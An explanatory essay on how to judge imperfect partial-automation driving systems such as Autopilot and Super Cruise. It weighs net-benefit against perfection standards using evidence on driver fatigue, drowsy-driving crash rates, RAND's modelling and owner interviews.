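# Judging imperfect driver-assistance systems: net benefit, flawless operation, and the evidence on fatigue and crashes

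## What driver assistance does and how driving tires people

Partial automation steers an ordinary car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (General Motors), BlueCruise (Ford) and ProPILOT Assist (Nissan). People disagree about how to judge it because it makes mistakes, a few of them dangerous, but also takes over work that many people find tiring. Under the net-benefit standard, a system is acceptable if the overall balance of harm and benefit, counting crashes, tiredness and convenience, is better with it than without it. Under the perfection standard, a system is acceptable only if it never fails dangerously, regardless of how the alternative would have performed.

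### Who does what at the wheel

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the six levels usually used to describe these systems. A Level 0 car has no driving automation. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2, called partial automation, it handles both at once. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no human supervision within its operating area. The driverless cars now carrying passengers are Level 4. A Level 5 system would work anywhere. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels in a single trip.

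For the driver, the big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2, according to the chart of the levels in SAE Update (2022), an SAE magazine, "You must constantly supervise these support features." A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under the SAE definitions, and remains responsible. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade association, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

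Driver assistance relies mainly on two features, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes how they work. Cameras, radar or both detect the road and other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a set distance from a vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. With both on, the driver's feet and sometimes hands have little to do, and the driver mainly has to watch, judge and step in. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a move from active controller to passive monitor.

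Carmakers divide the driving between person and system differently. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments within the lane, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Some systems require hands on the wheel, and others allow hands-free driving on certain roads. To check that the driver is still supervising, the car measures small forces on the steering wheel or follows the driver's eyes with a camera, then responds to inattention with lights, sounds and vibration. In its March 2024 ratings, IIHS found that many systems did this poorly, with reminders that were too late or too gentle.

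Crash avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, act only briefly, when a crash threatens. SAE leaves them out of its levels of automation because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. They are easy to confuse with partial automation because most cars with partial automation have them too, and because the names overlap. SAE uses "lane keeping assistance" for a brief corrective nudge, while Cooper and colleagues use "Lane Keep Assist" for the steady steering in a Level 2 car. The distinction matters for the evidence because IIHS has found that the emergency features, rather than partial automation, have a consistent record of reducing insurance claims.

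Partial automation fails in a few typical ways. Lane centring depends on detecting the lane, and when worn paint, glare or the crest of a hill hides the markings, the car may wander or follow the wrong line. Adaptive cruise control can track moving traffic well and still miss a stationary object, partly because radar constantly picks up bridges, signs and parked cars. A system that braked for all of them would be unusable, but filtering out those echoes risks filtering out a stopped lorry as well. The car may also brake hard for a hazard that is not there, which endangers whoever is following. Sometimes the system disengages suddenly, perhaps halfway round a bend, and leaves the driver a second or two to understand why. In its road and track tests, IIHS (2018) found uneven performance with stopped vehicles, hills and curves. Those cars are now eight years old and carmakers have revised their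 systems many times, but these weak spots are still a good guide to what a supervising driver is supposed to watch for.

### Sleepiness, active fatigue and passive fatigue

"Tired" can describe several conditions, which partial automation might affect quite differently. The European Commission's *Fatigue* (2015) defines sleepiness as the neurobiological need to sleep. It depends mostly on sleep loss and the time of day, so someone who slept four hours is sleepy before starting the engine. A monotonous road makes sleepiness harder to resist.

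Fatigue in the narrower sense comes from the task. Van Schagen (2021), in *Road Safety Thematic Report*, a review for the European Road Safety Observatory, lists both too much and too little work over too long a period among its causes. Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and passive fatigue states*, named these two conditions active and passive fatigue. Active fatigue comes from adjusting the controls continuously for a long time, as in heavy traffic or a crosswind. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never needs a response, and it builds up while the person appears to be doing nothing. Desmond and Hancock expected automation to change drivers' fatigue from active to passive.

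Sleepiness, active fatigue and passive fatigue can all slow reactions, but they have different remedies. A sleepy driver needs sleep, and a driver worn down by steering (active fatigue) needs less to do. A driver dulled by monitoring (passive fatigue) may need more to do; in one experiment, a trivia quiz eased this kind of fatigue. A feature that relieves active fatigue could therefore leave sleepiness unchanged and make passive fatigue worse.

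### How often drowsy drivers crash

In the latest official US count, 644 people died in 2024 in crashes involving drowsy drivers, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That was 1.6% of road deaths, and barely more than the 637 in 2023.

Hardly anyone who studies the subject, including NHTSA, believes the number, because it rests on police reports. Police have no roadside test for sleepiness as they do for alcohol, and many of their forms have no proper place to record it. The crash itself wakes a sleepy driver, and survivors have reasons not to admit they were drowsy. Even the specialist teams NHTSA sends to investigate a sample of crashes in depth marked attention before the crash as unknown for 82.9% of drivers who died, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes,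 United States, 2017–2021* (2024).

The foundation, a research charity set up by the American motoring clubs, tried to estimate the missing data. Its researcher used 20,292 drivers from the in-depth investigations to model how drowsiness varies with age, sex, hour, road, type of crash and other recorded facts, then applied the model to every driver of a car, van, pickup or SUV in a fatal crash. The model estimated that 17.6% of those crashes involved a drowsy driver, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9% to 23.4%. Over five years that makes nearly 30,000 deaths, more than seven times the police figure. In tests on drivers whose drowsiness was known but hidden from the model, its estimate of the drowsy share was off by 0.7 percentage points on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 655 of the investigated drivers had died, so the estimate assumes that drowsiness leaves the same traces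 in fatal crashes as in lesser ones. The estimate also misses drivers whom a short night had merely slowed, because investigators were to record drowsiness only if the driver had been asleep or dozing.

Macek (2026), writing for the Governors Highway Safety Association with support from General Motors, extended the foundation's figures to 2023 and got 6,326 deaths, ten times the official count of 633 at the time. She calls these deaths "caused by" drowsy driving, which is a stronger claim than the foundation makes. Its model estimates whether a driver was probably drowsy, not whether an alert driver would have avoided the crash. Researchers who watched video of drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes, most of them minor, judged about 9% of the crashes to involve drowsiness. Drivers in the same project were drowsy for about 1.6% of their ordinary driving time. For Europe, van Schagen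 puts the share at 15 to 20% of serious crashes, but warns that single studies range from 5% to 50% depending on definition and method.

The exact share of fatal crashes that involve tired drivers is uncertain, but it is fair to put it above a tenth. Walford (2026), in *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds*, reports a National Sleep Foundation estimate, based on a survey, that nearly 35 million people in the United States drive drowsy at least once a month.

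### Four ways partial automation could change the risk

The most obvious effect of driver assistance is that it spares effort. SAE Update describes carmakers advertising it as a way to reduce stress and relieve monotony. Experimental evidence supports the claim about effort, at least for full automation. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues put 108 students in a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. Some fought simulated gusts of wind, some drove normally, and some sat in a fully automated car and watched for a warning signal. Workload, the mental effort the task took, was highest with the gusts and lowest with the automation. The gusts also caused the most distress.

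The same relief may lower alertness. In a second experiment with 168 students, the researchers switched off the wind and the automation after 10 or 30 minutes, so that everyone drove by hand. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Drivers who had been watching the automation still took longer to brake, averaging 1.38 seconds, against 1.22 for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had steered against the wind. At motorway speed, a car travels about five metres in the time between the first two figures. Most drivers in every group hit the van, and none of the 28 who had spent half an hour with the automation avoided it.

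This is an old result from young volunteers in a simulator, and the automation was more complete than anything at Level 2, with no traffic to judge and no steering to check. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulators also prevent people from doing what they do to stay awake on real roads. Still, the drivers who had worked hardest reacted fastest. Over drives this short, sparing them the effort would have made them more comfortable but no safer, although the result might be different after several hours of hard steering.

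A third effect helps the tired driver. Drowsy drivers drift, and lane centring should prevent some of the resulting crashes by keeping the car in place through a lapse of a few seconds. The AAA Foundation found that nearly half of fatal drowsy crashes were road departures, and that an estimated 45% of drivers who crossed the centre line and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on were drowsy. How many of these crashes lane centring can prevent depends on where people use it. Level 2 systems typically work on interstate-type roads in free-flowing traffic and fair weather, while the largest number of fatal drowsy crashes happened on urban arterial roads and the highest share of drowsy drivers was on minor rural ones. Lane departure prevention also catches a drifting car, and it leaves the steering to the driver the rest of the time. Drifting is also one of the signs by which drivers can tell that they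 ought to stop, and lane centring removes it.

Partial automation might also encourage people to drive when they are tired. Van Schagen cites a Dutch survey in which about a fifth of car drivers admitted to having set off or kept going when they thought they were too tired. Many tired drivers open a window or turn up the music, which does little, instead of taking a nap, which would work. They might come to rely on lane centring in the same way. In 2007 the road authority in the Australian state of Victoria suggested that cruise control may help reduce fatigue on long drives, advice that Saxby and colleagues criticised. The National Sleep Foundation's *Sleep Health and Safety* (2026) lists adaptive cruise control among the technologies that make drowsy-driving crashes less likely. If a feature halved the danger of each tired mile but people drove twice as many tired miles, nobody would be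 safer. Experiments that put volunteers in a car at a fixed hour cannot detect this effect, because the researcher decides whether they drive.

It is therefore risky to treat feeling less tired and being more alert as the same outcome. Saxby and colleagues' automated group had the lowest workload and, after taking over, held their lane more steadily than the drivers who had been steering against the wind, yet they were the slowest to brake. Asking them only whether the trip was hard work would have given an encouraging answer. But the same group also reported the largest loss of energy, interest and concentration, and the researchers argue that these reports were a better warning than lane-keeping. People's judgement of their own sleepiness is less reliable. Van Schagen holds that drivers recognise the signs well, but a simulator study cited by the AAA Foundation found that drowsy drivers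 often underestimated how drowsy they were, and about 40% of respondents in the National Sleep Foundation's survey did not recognise basic warning signs.

A driver who arrives less worn out after six hours on the road has benefited, and the net-benefit standard counts that gain, but only as comfort. Determining whether the same driver would have braked in time for a stopped car five hours into the trip requires measurements of alertness or crash records.

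## Should an imperfect system be judged by its net benefit?

The argument for judging a flawed system by its net benefit comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) argued that economists too often compared an existing arrangement with an ideal one, found a gap and concluded that the existing arrangement had failed. He called this the nirvana approach and, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, accused the economist Kenneth Arrow of taking it. Demsetz wanted instead to compare arrangements that could really exist, all of them flawed, and choose whichever seemed likely to do best. In a passage that Conversable Economist (2021) quotes, he still lets the analyst use the ideal to measure how far each real option falls short.

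Demsetz thought the nirvana approach led people into three fallacies, all of which appear in arguments about driver assistance. The "grass greener" fallacy is to infer from a flaw in an existing system that an alternative would be better. For example, someone might read about a car that followed the wrong lane line into a barrier and conclude that people are safer steering by hand. That may be right, but the crash alone doesn't show it. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore a remedy's drawbacks, as when someone demands that a car never miss a parked lorry without considering the false braking that would result. The "people could be different" fallacy is to blame an arrangement for ordinary human behaviour. Critics of automation commit it when they compare the machine with a driver who never gets tired, and carmakers commit it when they rely on drivers to watch the road attentively for hours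 with nothing to do.

Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz had broken his own rule two years before he stated it, in an essay on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. This is easy to do because people tend to idealise the option they favour. An enthusiast who judges today's distracted or hungover drivers against the driverless car of the future is also comparing something real with something ideal.

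### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves applied this way of thinking to self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the American research organisation RAND. They compared three policies, which would let consumers buy the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Some people would call the 90% threshold nearly perfect. For each policy, they added up the projected road deaths over the following decades.

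*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates deaths per year with and without automated cars. All of its inputs are the user's own hypotheses. The user sets how fast travel would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also sets how much extra driving automated cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars already sold.

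The core of the arithmetic is short. Leaving aside changes in travel, the deaths avoided in a year are

*deaths without the new cars × share of miles the new cars drive × how much safer they are*

If 40,000 people would otherwise die on the roads each year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles would save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 28,800. One year at the advanced stage saves as many lives as 144 years at the starting stage, so the total number of lives saved depends mostly on how soon the advanced stage arrives.

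RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing the cars early with waiting. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years, they save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save an estimated 580,000 by 2070, even though buyers take them up faster and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. Early release saved more lives in most of the 500 scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

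Early release wins every comparison largely because of the study's assumptions. Each mile that moves from an average driver to a safer car lowers expected deaths, so waiting can win only if early release slows later progress or adds a lot of driving. Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars improve largely by driving, so a small fleet improves slowly. They found that deaths would be about equal if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same places, with a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo's approach falls between selling early and waiting, since the public uses its cars as taxis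 that the company can monitor and withdraw.

Adoption has also been far slower than in RAND's early-release example. In 2026 the three main American companies had fewer than 4,000 driverless taxis on the road, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles.

Kalra and Groves did not recommend selling cars just because they were slightly better than average. They thought this threshold might be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that a "middle ground" might save the most lives, according to a passage in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the report.

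### Why the result does not carry over to partial automation

The cars in RAND's model do all the driving, so each has a crash rate of its own, which better software lowers. Partial automation has no such rate. Its safety depends on how often the machine makes a dangerous error and how often the person fails to catch it:

*crashes from machine errors = dangerous errors per mile × share of them the driver misses*

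Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them, causing one crash every million miles. The carmaker then cuts errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who now rarely sees errors, stops expecting them and misses one in 50. Crashes double to one every 500,000 miles, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors. Nobody has shown that this happens with real systems, but passive fatigue could plausibly cause it, and drivers in simulator experiments by Saxby and colleagues braked later after a period of watching the automation.

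A system's good record under supervision may also be due in large part to the supervisor. Test drivers of automated vehicles in California took over unexpectedly 159,840 times in about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or once every 23 miles, according to *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021). Companies had trained these drivers to anticipate the car's mistakes. Goodall doubts that ordinary owners, who may be distracted, tired or new to the technology, would do as well.

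Groves also argues for driverless cars because they are never drunk, distracted or tired. This argument fails for driver-assistance systems too, because the person supervising them can still be drunk, distracted or tired.

Estimates for partial automation therefore need a different kind of model. AAA's *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* (2023) simulated future crashes and predicted the probability that driver assistance would avoid each one. This method works for estimating the crashes a feature prevents, but the model needs a separate term for crashes the feature causes by steering wrongly or making the driver less attentive.

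### A formula for net harm

One driver and one year are enough to set out the comparison. Let M₀ be the miles driven without the system and r₀ the crash rate on them, and let M₁ and r₁ be the same two quantities with it. Then

*change in crashes = M₁ × r₁ − M₀ × r₀*

Here r₁ is the rate for person and machine together, whatever the cause of the crash. The two mileages differ because people may drive more when driving is easier. To get from crashes to net benefit, put a money value h on the harm of an average crash. Then add C, the worth of a more comfortable drive on trips the person would have made anyway, and T, the worth of the extra trips:

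*net benefit = h × (M₀r₀ − M₁r₁) + C + T*

The price of the system comes off the total.

A hypothetical driver who covers 10,000 miles a year at one crash per million miles can expect 0.01 crashes a year. A system that lowers the crash rate by 10% reduces this to 0.009. If the driver then finds motorways less tedious and covers 11,111 miles a year, the expected number returns to 0.01, so about 11% more driving cancels the gain. In general, when a system cuts the rate by a share s, the extra driving that cancels the benefit is s/(1 − s), which is 25% for a system that is 20% safer and 100% for one that is twice as safe. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, makes the same calculation for driverless cars. If they are 20% safer and raise total driving by 30%, crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04.

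Less extra driving cancels the benefit of partial automation, because drivers use it for only part of their mileage. If the system runs on 4,000 of the 10,000 miles and cuts the crash rate by 10% there, total crashes for the year fall by 4%, and about 400 extra miles cancel that reduction. The extra miles may also be riskier than average if people drive some of them tired.

The invented driver breaks even on crashes but still gains 1,111 miles of journeys that seemed worth making. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that harm per person matters more than harm per mile, because only a figure per person counts the extra driving. A reader replied that new trips have value that public-health accounting leaves out, and that society would not accept a 40 mph limit on interstate highways even though it would reduce crashes. Both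 are right. Koopman's measure captures M₁ × r₁ in the formula, and the reader's point concerns T.

Comfort can easily outweigh safety in the sum. Suppose the average crash does $100,000 of harm and the 10,000 miles take 200 hours. A 10% lower crash rate is then worth $100 a year, while comfort at a dollar an hour is worth $200. If the system instead raises the crash rate by 10%, it does $100 of harm but still provides $200 of comfort, so its net benefit is positive even though it makes the roads more dangerous. For a driver alone on an empty road this could be a reasonable trade, and people accept small risks for convenience every day. On a busy road, other people bear some of the added harm without getting any of the comfort.

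### Risk to people who did not choose it

Most of the ethical trouble with the net-benefit standard comes from that difference between who benefits and who is harmed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call it risk transfer. They cite Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which many people would reject although 900 fewer people die. Koopman gives a starker example in which every American car becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by cars that ran a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that people care about more than the total number of deaths.

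Official bodies have accepted net benefit as a test to different degrees. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that automated driving should be licensed only if it promises less harm than human driving. An ethics report for the European Commission in 2020 went further and said that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

Defenders of the net-benefit standard can answer that human drivers impose risks on strangers all the time. Someone who drives while exhausted, for example, endangers cyclists who never agreed to the risk. A lower crash rate will also usually protect both bystanders and occupants, so the objection has force only when gains and losses fall on different people. For those cases, the standard can add the condition that no broad group ends up at substantially higher risk. This does not bring back the perfection standard, because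 the system is still compared with a real alternative. The condition needs the words "broad" and "substantially". Without them, it could forbid almost any change, because dividing road users finely enough will always produce a group that loses.

For partial automation, a sensible rule would let a person's comfort offset risk to that person, but not risk to anyone else. This is stricter than the usual thinking about speed limits, where everyone's convenience counts against everyone's danger. The cases differ because nearly everyone both gains from a speed limit and bears its risk, while only the owners of newer cars gain from lane centring.

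People today can also bear risk for the benefit of later generations. More deaths now might be worth it if they speed up a technology that later saves many more lives. Koopman and Widen consider this ethically controversial, and suggest that the industry takes roughly that position when it pushes for light regulation. They point to 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian far earlier in testing than human fatality rates would predict. RAND's most permissive policy avoids the problem because cars sold under it are already safer than the average driver. A carmaker would face the problem if it used its customers' supervised driving to train a future driverless system while that driving was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

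### New kinds of failure

Automated cars make mistakes that a person would not. They have driven into floodwater and through a police operation in which officers had drawn their guns. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which these vehicles crash or disengage are routine for humans.

A death is not worse just because its cause is strange. People fall asleep at the wheel or drive home drunk, which a computer never does, and it would be odd to prefer deaths from these causes because they are familiar. If a machine's strange failures kill fewer people than the familiar failures of human drivers, the net-benefit standard rightly favours the machine.

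The worry that failures may come together is harder to answer. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so last year's crash rate is a fair guide to next year's, but thousands of cars with the same software can go wrong on the same day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions because the traffic lights were out. A defective update could cause a similar failure at speed, and people could not have foreseen it from the earlier safety record. Koopman has suggested that companies restart their count of safe miles after major updates.

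But shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car at once, whereas each new human driver makes a beginner's errors from scratch. On balance, shared failure is a reason to demand a larger margin than a past average would suggest and to release updates to a few cars first, but it does not show that net benefit is the wrong test. With partial automation, the driver is supposed to be the independent safeguard, but this works only while the driver is paying attention.

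### Which driver and which car to compare with

Goodall observes that a car as safe as the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To compare average driving with model driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, he used data from the largest American naturalistic study, which filmed more than 3,500 people over about 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Analysts had coded 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of driving without a crash. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes and an estimated 18.7% of the driving, which implies a crash rate about two-thirds of the average, or 13.5 crashes per million miles against 20.2. Both rates include low-speed bumps that are never reported to the police.

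A car that is 10% safer than average would have 18.2 crashes per million miles on this scale, 35% more than a model driver, so a careful person would be less safe in it. Supporters of the net-benefit view reply that these cars replace the drivers who are on the road, including the bad ones, so a regulator who wants fewer deaths should compare them with the average. The average is the right baseline for policy, but a buyer should compare the system with his or her own driving on the roads where it works. The type of road matters because in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest.

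Almost all of the model driver's advantage came from attention. Drivers selected only for being attentive had 13.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 20.1 for drivers selected only for being sober. Partial automation could therefore do harm by making drivers less attentive, even if it prevented other errors. Goodall's figures also imply that excluding tired drivers lowers the crash rate by less than 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 9% of crashes involve drowsiness. Much of the tiredness may have been missed because it was judged from short clips.

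The result also depends on which car the system is compared with. In what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy, a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking, which makes the car safer than older cars, and then adds automated steering, which cancels part of that gain. The company can truthfully say that its cars crash less than the average vehicle, although drivers would be safer with the steering feature off. Koopman and Widen think something like this may already happen with supervised systems. They cite a 2023 analysis, also by Goodall, in which early users of one such feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

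Demsetz advised comparing real alternatives, and the real alternative to partial automation is usually the same new car with its crash avoidance systems working and the lane centring switched off, rather than an old car with no electronics.

### Early deaths, trust and tolerance for machines

A single early death can lead to many more if it turns people against a technology that would have prevented them. Kalra, whose research favours early release, said that a backlash after a crash by even a relatively safe vehicle "could grind the industry to a halt", resulting in the greatest loss of life over time. Advocates of net benefit should therefore count loss of trust in their estimates, as a lower chance of reaching the years in which the technology would save the most lives.

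Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how a company can lose trust. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car and was dragged about 20 feet as it pulled over. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), a law professor's reply to questions from US senators, reports that Cruise showed regulators a video of the original collision without mentioning the dragging. The company paid a settlement and a criminal fine, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. The concealment did at least as much damage as the injury, so honest reporting might protect trust with less harm than decades of delay.

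People also seem to tolerate less harm from machines than from other people. In one Chinese survey, respondents found automated cars tolerable only when they were four or five times as safe as human drivers. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* takes the contrary view: "The human driver is the control group." On that view, a death is equally bad whether a person or a machine caused it, and a stricter standard for machines means more deaths overall.

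Part of the double standard seems to come from unfamiliarity and should fade with experience, but there are also reasons for it. People can hold a drunk driver to account, and they want to know who will be responsible when a machine causes a crash. Koopman and Widen note that no court excuses a culpable act because of the defendant's general record: "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They argue that a computer which runs a red light should count as negligent, with its manufacturer responsible, even if it has halved the death rate. This is persuasive about compensation and blame, but it does not settle whether the car should be on the road, since a society can make a company pay for every negligent crash and still want the cars. Under partial automation, the driver may also be blamed for an error that began with the machine.

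### Driverless cars as a public-health measure

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in *The New York Times* that driverless cars were a public-health breakthrough. He compared them to a drug that works so well that researchers stop the trial early, because continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. Speaking to NPR about deaths on American roads, he said, "If this was a disease, we would have declared war" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter from doctors and nurses that asked governments to clear a regulatory path for driverless cars. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the letter relied on a study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The study, written by Waymo's own employees, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or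 worse than human drivers had on the same streets.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets Slotkin's argument beside an opposing one from a book on driving intelligence. One of the book's co-authors says that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by saying that cancer patients die anyway. Several readers objected that doctors expect deaths in a cancer trial and stop it when patients on the drug do worse than those in the control group. The readers are right about this, and the book's argument amounts to the perfection standard.

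The drug comparison also raises problems for Slotkin's argument. Pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not consented. In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a committee independent of the manufacturer usually decides whether to stop. But the evidence on driverless cars compares different drivers in different cars, and mostly comes from the company that sells the rides.

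A company's interest in a result does not make the result false, but outsiders need to be able to check it. Liu, who expects driverless cars to prove safer in the end, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location data. No other developer releases enough data for such an analysis, and the doctors' letter asks the federal government to close that gap. Access to data has also been a problem with partial automation. After a fatal crash in 2019 in which a driver was relying on Tesla's driver assistance, Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car, according to Smith. Smith thinks the company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for safety until enough miles have accumulated.

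Comparing death rates takes a great deal of driving. Americans had 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one per 84 million. If a new kind of car had no deaths at all, it would have to cover about three times that distance, some 250 million miles, before researchers could rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. Any death would raise the requirement, and showing a modest improvement would take far more miles. By 2026 Waymo had covered at least 200 million miles, and Koopman told The New Republic that a conclusion about deaths would need a billion. Injuries are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner, which is why the public-health case is based on them.

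Critics also bring up extra travel. Streetsblog NYC (2026) expects driverless taxis to draw passengers from public transport, which it puts at 95% safer than cars. Driving 25% more would cancel Zipper's 20% improvement, whereas an 85% improvement would outweigh even six times as much driving. Extra driving therefore matters more for partial automation, which has never shown a safety margin near 85%. But even with an 85% improvement, a passenger who switches from the underground to a driverless taxi could face a higher risk. If the taxi has 15% of an ordinary car's risk and the train has 5%, the passenger's risk per mile triples.

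Zipper's broader objection is that driverless cars compete with cheaper ways to save lives, such as automatic speed limiters, roundabouts and protected cycle lanes. This extends Demsetz's comparison to more options. A measure can beat the status quo and still be a poor use of money and political attention. Zipper accepts that governments can do several of these things at once, but he mainly worries that the promise of driverless cars will give them an excuse to put off the rest. That risk is a good reason to adopt the other measures, but only a weak reason to keep driverless cars off the road.

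### When a demand for near-perfection is reasonable

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that rules based on a notion of absolute safety could block automated vehicles altogether, and notes that people accept some risk when they see enough benefit. Few participants in the debate demand outright perfection. Even Koopman, one of the industry's most persistent critics, sees no reason to wait for it once a system meets a set of minimum requirements, including a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no substantial shift of risk onto any group, and no unjustified breaking of traffic rules. But a long enough list of requirements can keep out a system that saves many lives and narrowly fails one of them.

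For particular faults, though, insisting on near-perfection can be right, most clearly when the fault is cheap to fix. Suppose a fleet prevents ten deaths a year overall, but a flaw in how it recognises stopped school buses causes one, and a $2 million software change would remove the flaw. The company should make the change even though the net benefit is already positive, because the car without the flaw is also a real alternative, and a better one. Demsetz's method leads to the same answer if the repaired system is among the options. Koopman and Widen predict that people will react badly to patterns of loss that a company could have avoided at reasonable cost, even where total harm has fallen, and that reaction would be justified.

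The case is stronger still when someone has already described the fault. According to Smith, a federal advisory committee warned a year before the San Francisco power cut that driverless cars might fail at junctions without working signals. After the Cruise accident, he assumed that every company would make its cars able to detect something underneath them, but Waymo cars then killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested otherwise. The demand is also reasonable where designers chose the dangerous behaviour. Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, and removing that behaviour required no new technology.

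Partial automation has some faults that can readily be corrected and others that may involve a trade-off. If a reminder comes too late or too gently to bring a driver's eyes back to the road, the problem is mostly one of settings, and there is little excuse for not changing them. Detecting more stopped lorries, however, may also cause more false braking. In that case, it is sensible to demand the setting that does the least harm in total, along with a clear warning to drivers that the system will miss some stopped vehicles.

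## What owners report and what the public says it would accept

Under the net-benefit standard, a more comfortable drive counts as a gain, and only drivers can say how tiring a drive felt. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022, for 78 minutes on average. They asked an open question about the benefits and risks of Autopilot, which Tesla designed for motorways, and of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a trial version of software that extends driver assistance to city streets. They then counted how many people raised each theme. For Autopilot, 73 people mentioned a lower workload and 33 mentioned less stress. One was a programmer who thought hard all day at work and wanted a break from that on the highway.

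Because the question did not mention tiredness, some people who felt the relief may not have brought it up. The choice of interviewees probably had a larger effect in the opposite direction, making relief seem more common than it is. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the interviewees were men and nearly a third were engineers. Someone who had tried Autopilot, found it nerve-racking and stopped using it was unlikely to volunteer.

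Of the same drivers, 25 said FSD Beta raised their workload and 19 said it added stress, because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. One driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip to work. FSD Beta did more of the driving than Autopilot but was more tiring to use, so the relief seems to depend on how far the driver trusts the system.

By 2024 some owners found Full Self-Driving restful. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who had used it for at least six months, 15 of whom reported using it at least 90% of the time. Two called driving with it "less draining", and another had driven "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand. Others still found it stressful to wonder how the car would respond. One said they had to start building trust again after every software update.

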